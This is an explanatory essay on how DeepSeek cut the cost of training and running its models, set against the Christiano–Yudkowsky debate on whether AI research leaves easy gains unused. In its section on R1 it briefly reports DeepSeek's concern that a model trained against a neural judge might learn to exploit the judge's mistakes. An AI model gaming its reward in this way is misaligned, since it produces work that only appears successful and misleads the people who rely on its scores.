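# Efficiency gains by resource-constrained AI labs, and what they show about market efficiency in AI research

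## What would show that AI research is an efficient market

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released a large language model called V3 in December 2024 and a second model, R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time, and both were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. American export controls prevented DeepSeek from buying the most capable AI chips. Even so, the company estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, far less than most observers assumed the leading American labs were spending.

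Those labs had more money, chips and staff, so if somebody could build a nearly equal model at that price, it is odd that they had not already done it. They may have left easy improvements unused, or the low figure may have a more ordinary explanation. Economists have long debated a similar question, whether investors leave bargains on the stock exchange. *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, defines an efficient market as one where smart individuals should doubt that they can spot a mispriced asset. It introduces a book by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and extends the question to other human endeavours. Research-market efficiency is the claim that competition among well-funded AI labs leaves few large, cheap and findable improvements unused for long.

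Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, through better algorithms, data or engineering. If that requirement halves every year, a result that once took eight million chip-hours takes one million three years later on the same chips. An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result, so a 2x multiplier halves the compute. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains from all such improvements.

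Final-run cost also needs to be distinguished from development cost. Final-run cost is only the price of the chip-hours in the run that produced the released model. Development cost also includes failed runs, experiments, staff, data and hardware. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a final-run cost.

### Why competition should use up the easy gains

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for efficiency in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that AI would transform the economy over several years rather than in weeks. Much of his argument depends on what competitors do when money is at stake. If someone can raise a given sum to train a world-changing system, he wrote, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much and train a weaker one, which would still have earned absurd profits. By this reasoning, competitors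 seeking profit would build a series of weaker systems before anyone built the world-changing one.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in a long text chat, where Christiano made the point about research more directly. He said that an individual project can improve hugely by learning one trick it had lacked, but the leading projects mostly cannot, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit". They are left with many small improvements, which add up to smooth progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined a later session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, made the argument statistically. He said that when thousands or millions of people contribute, the law of large numbers works well as a first approximation, in past computer science as elsewhere. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), paraphrased the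 argument bluntly as saying that if a trivial change would make a company's product ten times better, the company will make it.

This view allows for some surprises, and Christiano's numbers were fairly loose. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he called a 2x cut in training time "par for the course" for some people at Google thinking about architectures for a while. He expected the room for such gains to shrink eventually, "but not by 2024". He valued even the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, at only about 3x over a well-maintained version of the older design it replaced. A doubling of efficiency at DeepSeek in late 2024 would therefore fit his view, but a tenfold gain from one inexpensive trick would count against it.

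His confidence also depended on how crowded a field was. He used two working rules: slow, steady progress by many people makes a giant jump unlikely, and a field worth a lot of money will usually have many people in it. He acknowledged that both describe only what is typical. In 2021 he thought language modelling was not very competitive yet, and three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. Spending on language models had grown enormously by the time V3 appeared, so by his reasoning, large undiscovered improvements should have become rarer.

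Christiano's aside about new competitors in the September chat fits DeepSeek better than anything else in these exchanges. He allowed that a giant win could come from a new competitor improving faster than the incumbents, but he bet that it would first appear slightly behind the existing best, where rivals could see it coming.

On Christiano's view, we should expect gradual improvement only in quantities that many people work hard to improve. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained this to Yudkowsky using the history of flight. Cost per mile travelled should improve gradually because many people work hard on it, but height flown need not, because almost nobody worked on it before the first aeroplanes. Training cost might be more like height flown if rich AI labs in 2024 cared about the best model and hardly at all about the cheapest. Even then, a lab that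 halves the compute needed for a given result can use the saved compute to train a stronger model, so any lab short of compute for its next project has a reason to want efficiency gains.

### Why it might not

Yudkowsky objected that all this assumes people know where to look. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something knowable that few people yet know. In a follow-up to the September chat, he told Christiano that Christiano's picture has no room for secrets, because everyone in it sees which technical path is worth pursuing and several well-funded groups are already on it. In the history Yudkowsky knew, inventions often came from areas with too little investment to guarantee that two groups would try the same thing. When DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built the Go program AlphaGo, plenty of companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about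 fifteen people with access to a corporation's chips was trying to build a system like it.

Money alone does not fix this. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation in 2021, most of them applying known techniques to another language or making a small modification that would beat the record by 1.2% and earn a publication. He thought people in such a field could miss a large possible gain "for arbitrarily long amounts of time". Some secrets are also a matter of skill. The ingredients of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had precedents elsewhere in the field, but according to Yudkowsky only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

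Yudkowsky doubted that even real markets are as efficient as Christiano's argument required. In a second September conversation, with Christiano and Cotra, he pointed out that share prices were only then falling over the troubles of the Chinese property firm Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. Stock trading has far more participants than AI research and much lower barriers to entry.

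Christiano responded by asking for predictions. If a whole industry can overlook a large gain indefinitely, he said, an outsider should have a fair chance of far outperforming Google at translation. He could not see why Yudkowsky would put the chance of such an upset at 50% for world-changing AI but under 10% for translation. The September chat had ended without an agreed bet, and in November Yudkowsky conceded that his view mostly implies that the future is hard to predict. This is a real weakness, because someone who holds that almost anything might happen gets little credit when a particular surprise does. Soon afterwards, the two recorded opposing forecasts about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal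 scores in July 2025, which at those odds is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agreed that labs want cheap improvements, but they disagreed about how much of the space of possible improvements a crowd of motivated people will search. That is why the word "findable" matters so much in the definition of research-market efficiency. It also makes DeepSeek an interesting case. By 2024, training large language models was the most crowded part of AI, so Yudkowsky's argument about thin investment applies least there. He himself granted that a gold rush could turn a field into one of many small, steady gains. A big overlooked improvement in that area would count against Christiano's position far more than AlphaGo did, while the absence of one would barely count against Yudkowsky's.

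### Four explanations of a cheap model

Only one of the usual explanations of DeepSeek's low costs conflicts with research-market efficiency.

The missed-gains explanation is that DeepSeek found improvements which richer labs could have used profitably and had overlooked. The ordinary-progress explanation is that its costs were what the usual yearly fall in cost would lead anyone to expect. According to the different-constraints explanation, DeepSeek's methods paid off because its chips were limited, and were worth less to labs with better ones. The follower explanation is that DeepSeek spent less because others had already shown what works, and because it could learn from their models' outputs. (Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one goes by the name of distillation.)

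In the table, a compute-rich lab is one with a frontier-scale compute budget. Labs with roughly a tenth of that or less are compute-poor.

| If this explanation is right | Size of the gain against trend | Surprise among insiders | Speed of copying | When a compute-rich lab adopts the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed gains | Well above trend | High: experts at rich labs did not know the methods or had wrongly dismissed them | Fast, since the methods are cheap and useful to everyone | Its costs fall sharply, or its next model jumps |
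| Ordinary progress | On trend or close to it | Low about the size, perhaps higher about who did it | Little to copy; rivals reach similar costs on their own at about the same time | Small benefit, because it already has equivalents |
| Different constraints | Above trend on restricted chips, near it on the best ones | Respect for the engineering, little shock at the ideas | Patchy: other chip-limited labs copy first | Much smaller benefit than DeepSeek had |
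| Follower | Cheap next to the leader's bill, with no lead in capability | Low about methods, perhaps some about how quickly a follower can catch up | Other followers soon repeat the feat | Little benefit at the frontier, with nobody ahead to learn from |

The last column best distinguishes between the explanations. Insiders' surprise is weaker evidence, since people misremember what they expected and a rival's employees have reasons to seem unimpressed. The speed of copying is also ambiguous, because rivals who match a low price within months may have copied the method or may already have had it but not used it.

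Several of these explanations could be true together, with one accounting for a 2x saving and another for the next 2x. A smaller example is EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Its typical score on that test was 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it, Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, the program on which EfficientZero built. Another researcher in the conversation, Beth Barnes, made a comment that fits the missed-gains explanation. She thought one of the key additions was "super obvious" and could not see why DeepMind had not tried it; people had been talking about it since around 2018.

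The other three came from the rest of the discussion. Christiano estimated that the field had been improving by about 4x, then 2x, then 4x in successive years, which would make the result ordinary. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was speculating in a private capacity, wondered whether the addition hurt performance on board games, in which case a lab that wanted one algorithm for everything had good reason to leave it out. Christiano also pointed out that combining two published methods would have beaten the record, so the newcomers relied heavily on work others had funded.

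He would have changed his mind if DeepMind had worked at least as hard on this test after MuZero and got nowhere. He would then have given a similar-sized outside project only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress. But as far as he could tell, DeepMind had barely tried. MuZero did not hold the record on the test when it came out, and a small academic group took the record in late 2020. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek, because an unused improvement counts against efficiency only if somebody with resources wanted it. Even when many researchers work on Atari, very few may be working on Atari from 100,000 frames.

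### Abnormal compared with what?

The second column of the table has a problem that finance met first. Suppose a share earns far more than others. Investors may have underpriced it, or the higher return may have compensated its owners for risk. Nobody can say which without a theory of what a share with that risk ought to earn. Campbell (2014) credits the economist Eugene Fama with first stating this "joint hypothesis problem". In *My Life in Finance*, Fama says the main point of his 1970 review of the subject was that one can test market efficiency only in the context of a model of how the market sets prices. He told his interviewer Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that to claim prices reflect all available information, you must first take a stance on what the price should be. As Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains, a failed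 test could therefore mean that the market was inefficient, the pricing model was wrong, or both.

For AI, the pricing model is the normal rate of software progress. A model that needs little compute looks abnormal only relative to an assumed rate, and the conclusion can depend mostly on that assumption. In their September conversation, Christiano and colleagues compared rough guesses about how much software progress equals a doubling of compute. Christiano guessed about a year's worth. Yudkowsky had just suggested, offhand, that twice the hardware might bring things forward by three months. If a DeepSeek model needed a tenth of the compute of an equally good predecessor, that would be about 3.3 halvings. At Christiano's rate of one halving a year, DeepSeek would have made more than three years of progress in the time between the two models. At Yudkowsky's rate of one every three months,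 it would have made ten months of progress, which would be no faster than normal if the predecessor was a year old.

The choice of measure causes the same problem. In that conversation, Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of trend DeepMind's AlphaZero had been at Go. Using stones, the game's handicap unit, and excluding the part due to extra compute, he got about six years. Using Elo points, a rating based on game results, he got eleven years before corrections and seven to nine after them. His final best guess was about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight because they made past progress look predictable, but Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014. If a careful person's estimate can move from six years to ten in one conversation, for a board game with decades of records, we shouldn't expect a precise answer for the cost of a language model,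 where people disagree about what "equally good" means.

Campbell adds that the economist Lars Hansen came to see the joint hypothesis as an opportunity as much as a problem, and this partly applies to AI as well. Anyone already confident that labs waste little can treat DeepSeek's costs as a measurement of how fast software was progressing. But they can't then use the same costs as evidence that labs waste little.

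### How much one episode can prove

Even with the normal rate settled, DeepSeek is only one lab, so its results are limited evidence. Christiano complained to Yudkowsky that nobody can win much of an argument by citing isolated events to which the other side would have given a 10% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a shock this size over a couple of years is 10% if the research market is efficient and 30% if it isn't. A reader who started at even odds should then favor inefficiency by three to one. An equally informative run of quiet years would cancel that update, but quiet years get little news coverage.

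Selection weakens the evidence further. If twenty labs each have a one-in-twenty chance of a startling result through luck alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get it, and people will write about that lab. Christiano also allowed for selection in the September chat, saying that a return of ten times the research spending would not surprise him in a case "selected for working well".

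DeepSeek was short of chips, was following other labs and had talented engineers, so its record alone cannot show which of these made its models cheap. Other labs can help separate these causes. A compute-poor follower that does not use DeepSeek's methods gives some idea of how much following saves by itself, and a compute-rich lab that adopts them shows how useful they are when chips are plentiful.

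## How did DeepSeek make its models cheaper to train and run?

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and generates one token at a time. Every token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. These steps require arithmetic and memory. They also require constant communication between chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one.

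DeepSeek found savings in all of these, often by using less of one and more of another. Its reports include several ablations, which are tests that add or remove one method and leave everything else unchanged. Most of these tests use smaller models than the one DeepSeek released. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that full-size tests would have cost too much, so DeepSeek tried each method on small models, tuned it briefly at larger scale and then combined the methods in one big run. We therefore know roughly what individual methods did in trials, but not what V3 would have cost without any of them.

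### A smaller key-value cache

For each token, the attention step computes keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value is the information it passes on to them. Attention runs in many parallel copies, or heads, so each token has many keys and values in every layer. The model stores them in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. But the chip must read the cache from memory every time it generates a token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

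Others had shrunk the cache before DeepSeek. In 2019 Noam Shazeer at Google proposed that all heads share one set of keys and values, and in 2023 Joshua Ainslie and colleagues, also at Google, proposed that each group of heads share a set. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B uses the grouped method.

DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, first appeared in its V2 model in 2024. It compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the layer, the steps are:

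c = D·h

keys = K·c, values = V·c

In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 uses a learned matrix to compress the 7,168 numbers representing a token to 512. Two other learned matrices turn those 512 numbers into separate keys and values for all 128 heads, so the cache needs to hold only the 512 numbers and another 64 that carry the token's position.

Each layer of V3 therefore stores 576 numbers per token. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes up 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 KB. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 groups of heads that store a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Its cache takes up 8 × 2 × 128 × 126 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, or about 516 KB, which is 7.3 times as much. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 9 GB and Llama's 66 GB. If V3 stored full keys and values for every head, it would need about 4 MB per token.

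According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the compressed version performs about as well as ordinary attention. Rebuilding the keys and values takes some extra arithmetic. The method mainly helps at inference, so it explains little of V3's low training cost.

### A large model that uses few of its parameters

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture of experts gives each layer many separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Google researchers published language models of this kind in 2017. Each of V3's layers after the first three has 256 experts to choose from and one more that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. Each token uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%.

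This mainly saves arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, plus some for attention. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still needs memory for all 671 billion parameters. And because its experts sit on different chips, the chips must exchange far more data than they would with one feed-forward network per layer.

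V3 does almost ten times less arithmetic per token than Llama, but that isn't a clean measure of how much the design helps. When DeepSeek compared the two models before fine-tuning, V3 scored well above Llama on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 61.6 to 49.0, while Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a large and varied collection. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text since V2, which probably accounts for some of V3's lead on tests like MATH. A dense model trained on the same text as V3 would have been a fairer comparison.

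DeepSeek's own addition was to split the experts into smaller ones. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses two of them, which allows 2,016 combinations. If each expert is split into four and each token uses eight, the experts do the same amount of computation per token, but there are about 410 trillion possible combinations. Each expert can then specialise more narrowly.

A mixture of experts also has to spread its work evenly. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips holding the rest sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Earlier designs added an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that training minimises along with the model's prediction errors. A heavy penalty makes the model's predictions worse. V3 instead gives each expert an adjustable bias. The bias affects which eight experts the layer chooses, but not how it weights their outputs. After each training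 step, DeepSeek's software lowers the bias of overused experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount.

DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. Replacing the older penalty with the bias raised the score on the coding test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3 and on MATH from 37.2 to 39.6. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

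A further experiment suggests that the bias helped because it let experts specialize in different kinds of text, such as code, rather than because it removed the penalty. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with a penalty that required balance within every sequence of text, and 2.253 with either the bias or a looser penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of sequences. At 3 billion parameters, the error was 2.085 with the stricter penalty and 2.080 with either alternative. V3 also kept a very weak penalty within sequences as a safeguard.

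### Eight-bit arithmetic

V3 performed most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16. In theory, this doubles the speed of those multiplications. FP8 also halves the memory needed for values stored in that format and the amount of data sent when routing tokens to their experts. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no large open-weight model that had used it before V3.

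Storing numbers in 8 bits causes rounding errors, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Engineers usually rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits the format, but a single extreme number then pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled much smaller groups, with 128 numbers at a time for the model's intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters, so an extreme number reduces the precision of only its own group.

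DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which made 8-bit training harder because they keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a preliminary test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. It also kept the more sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, at higher precision.

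In trials on two models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, FP8 training kept the prediction error within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek considers a difference that small to be within the normal randomness of training. By that standard, the gain from better load balancing was also small, at about 0.2% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting the next two tokens

V3 also learned to predict the token after the next one. The idea is that a model learns more from the same text if it has more to predict. Earlier in 2024, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta had proposed training models to predict several tokens at once. Their version predicted the extra tokens independently of one another, whereas DeepSeek added a one-layer module that predicts each further token from the ones before it.

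DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters and 540 billion training tokens. Scores rose from 44.5 to 53.7 on HumanEval and from 72.3 to 74.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the error on the Pile barely changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance may explain part of the large gains on it here and in the load-balancing test.

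DeepSeek can discard the extra module at inference and keep the better scores with no added computation. It can also use the module to speed up generation through speculative decoding, which other researchers had developed earlier. The module predicts a second token with little computation, and the main model checks the prediction during its next pass. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of these predictions were right, and that V3 generated text 1.8 times as fast. Most of the saving is in memory traffic, because reading the parameters once now yields almost two tokens. However, the total number of tokens the chips can produce across all users falls slightly.

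### Working around slow connections

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 GB per second but left the arithmetic that AI training relies on at full speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips in groups of eight, called nodes. Chips in the same node communicate over these links, and chips in different nodes over a slower network. Each layer's experts were spread across 64 chips in eight nodes, so tokens constantly had to move between chips. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for their data.

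DeepSeek used a training schedule called DualPipe to reduce the time its chips spent idle. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass for one chunk of text with the backward pass for another, so the chips can calculate for one while data for the other are in transit. It also feeds text into the chain of chips from both ends, which shortens the idle periods when a batch starts and finishes. This requires a second copy of the parameters in memory. DualPipe borrows from a 2023 schedule by Qi and colleagues, which split the backward pass into two parts to fill idle time.

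DeepSeek also limited which experts a token could use, to reduce traffic on the slow network between nodes. A token's eight experts might otherwise sit in eight different nodes and require eight transfers. DeepSeek limited each token to four nodes, and so to at most four transfers, after which fast links within each node carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code for this traffic and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to run it. It also avoided splitting single matrices across chips, a common technique that depends heavily on fast links.

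DeepSeek also saved money through the layout of the network connecting its chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its two-level design costs about $4,390 per connected chip, compared with about $7,500 for a conventional three-level network. The design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek connected just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to "policy and regulatory constraints."

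V3 needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens of training text. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed about 390 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of the H800's rated 16-bit speed and 20% of its rated 8-bit speed. That is good but not exceptional for a run of this size. The biggest saving came from needing so little arithmetic per token. Without FP8 and DualPipe, though, a design with so much communication between chips would probably have run much more slowly.

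Slow connections also limit inference. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with one expert per chip and DeepSeek's network, communication alone would cap V3 at about 67 tokens per second per user. With Nvidia's much faster GB200 system, the theoretical cap would be about 1,200.

DeepSeek continued this work in V4, a pair of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that divides the experts into small waves, so that the chips can receive the tokens for the next wave while they calculate for the current one. With this software, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong conventional software, and up to 1.96 times as fast for some tasks that need quick responses. DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit on how many nodes a token could visit.

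The V4 report gives a formula for when communication stops being a bottleneck. Each token sent to an expert requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the expert's internal width. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for the larger V4 model. If a chip can perform no more than 6,144 operations in the time its connection takes to carry one byte, the calculation takes at least as long as the communication, and the two can overlap so that communication adds no delay. Faster connections would then add little, so DeepSeek advised chipmakers not to keep increasing connection speed beyond that point.

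### How R1 learned to reason

R1 started from V3's base model, the version that had only been trained to predict text. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The standard algorithm was PPO, which OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO compares each answer's score with a baseline, an estimate of how well the model is expected to do. This estimate comes from a separate value model, which is typically as large as the model being trained.

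DeepSeek had found a way to do without the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from almost a year before R1. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of n answers to the same question.
2. Each answer receives a reward, r₁ to rₙ.
3. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

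   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits how much one update can change, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. The two correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the model's training.

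GRPO mainly saves memory. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, PPO keeps three sets of model weights in memory: the current model, the reference copy and the value model. GRPO doesn't need the value model. But it usually needs many more answers per question, because each answer's score is useful mainly in comparison with the others. Efficient inference therefore matters during training too, and V3's small cache helps provide it.

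However, later research summarised in *OR Else* (2026) found that GRPO can favour longer answers, and the researchers' corrected version used fewer tokens. Unnecessarily long reasoning may therefore have offset some of the memory that GRPO saved.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, entirely through reinforcement learning, with no worked examples to imitate. The run lasted 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says the model was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer in the required format. Simple rules can check both. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the answers because it found that the model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). This also meant DeepSeek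 didn't have to train and run a judge.

R1-Zero's reasoning improved steadily, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of examples that people had helped to prepare. It then applied GRPO with rule-based rewards, including one for sticking to a single language. In the third stage, the model generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept the best ones and mixed them with material on other subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the resulting fine-tuning set at about 800,000 samples. The last stage was more GRPO, this time with neural networks scoring answers for helpfulness and safety.

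DeepSeek also distilled its own R1 model into V3. Before releasing R1, it used an internal version to produce training examples for V3's final fine-tuning. In a test on the older V2.5, such examples raised the score on the benchmark MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 31.1 to 37.4, without reinforcement learning on that model. The average MATH-500 answer also roughly doubled in length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so answers cost more to produce.

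### Cheaper attention for long texts

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and AI agents may have to work through whole collections of documents. Attention takes a lot of computation on texts this long because each new token draws on every earlier one. The total computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

V3.2, which DeepSeek released in late 2025, tackles this with sparse attention. Before the main attention step, a small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

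score(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short key for the earlier token, and each qₜⱼ is one of several short queries from the current token, with a weight wₜⱼ. The model then applies full attention only to the k tokens with the highest scores. If k is 2,000, the last token in a 100,000-token text attends to 2,000 earlier tokens instead of all of them. As *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains, the computation in the main attention step then grows in proportion to the text's length. The indexer's computation still grows with the square of the length, but this matters much less because the indexer is very small and runs at low precision.

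According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), sparse attention was the only change to the design since the previous version, and DeepSeek added it by training that model further rather than starting again. Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic but not the cache memory required, because the model may use any earlier token when processing a later one.

V4 also shrinks the cache, using two kinds of attention in alternating layers. Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry, then uses an indexer to pick the most relevant entries. In a text of one million tokens, that makes 250,000 entries, of which the larger model, V4-Pro, uses 1,024. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which makes about 7,800 entries for the same text, and uses all of them. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

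*DeepSeek-V4* reports that on a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per generated token and 10% of its cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. These savings depend on very long texts. On a short text, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because attention is a small part of the work and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion.

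V4-Flash is a better guide to savings on ordinary texts. It uses only 13 billion parameters per token, yet its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. By the six-operations rule, training still took about a quarter less arithmetic than V3's, and inference on short texts takes about a third as much as V3's. The new attention doesn't account for all of the improvement, because better data and a different training algorithm, Muon, also contributed.

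Another change in V4 costs compute instead of saving it. In an ordinary model, a single list of numbers represents a token on its way through the layers, and each layer adds its output to that list. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced before DeepSeek adopted them, use several parallel lists and let training decide how to mix them:

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

X stands for the lists (four in V4) and F for the layer's own calculation. The matrix A combines the lists into the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output, and B mixes the old lists. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many layers did this in succession. To fix this, it required that the entries of B are never negative and that every row and column adds up to 1, which stops the mixing from amplifying the numbers. This adds 6.7% to the time for a stage of training, which DeepSeek accepted in return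 for a more capable model.

V4 was harder to train than V3. DeepSeek never had to restart V3's training from an earlier checkpoint, but V4's error sometimes jumped suddenly. DeepSeek traced the jumps to the expert layers and found that choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters kept training stable. This made training take about 20% longer while it was on, so DeepSeek turned it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the fix works.

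DeepSeek released its next model, V4.1 Flash, in September 2026. It is designed for agents, which read far more text than they write. DeepSeek (2026) noted in its announcement that charges for reusing cached text often make up a large share of what agents cost. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network of 40 layers in two halves. In an ordinary model, the input has to pass through every layer because each layer builds its own part of the cache. In V4.1 Flash, the upper 20 layers build their parts from the output of layer 20, so most of the input only has to pass through the lower 20. The model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token. DeepSeek says it started from YOCO, a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues in which the upper layers share a cache produced by the lower ones.

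The model also shrinks the cache further. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's cache entries, and some also reuse that layer's selection of which entries are relevant. Other researchers had already tried each kind of sharing separately. Most of the cache is now stored as 4-bit numbers. The table shows how much the cache has shrunk. The figure for DeepSeek's first model is calculated from the company's statement that V4.1 Flash needs a cache 437 times smaller.

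| Model | Cache per token | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek V1 | about 389 KB | about 389 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 3.6 KB | about 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

The last column is hypothetical for the older models, which cannot handle texts that long. The figures for the two newest models leave out the small, fixed store for recent tokens. The cache shrank about 79-fold between V3 and V4.1 Flash. Storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for slightly less than a factor of four, and merging tokens and sharing entries between layers account for the remaining factor of about 20.

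When the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1 Flash does only about a quarter more arithmetic for each new token, if low-precision operations are given less weight. Part of the reason is that only the first indexer in the upper half of the model searches the whole text, while later ones search a shortlist of about 16,000 positions.

DeepSeek also added Engram, a table of 196 billion parameters in which the model looks up short runs of two to four tokens. The table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips, and looking something up takes almost no arithmetic. Even without this table, V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion for V4 Flash, so its smaller cache doesn't mean it needs less memory overall.

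## What did DeepSeek's models cost to develop?

The $5.6 million figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
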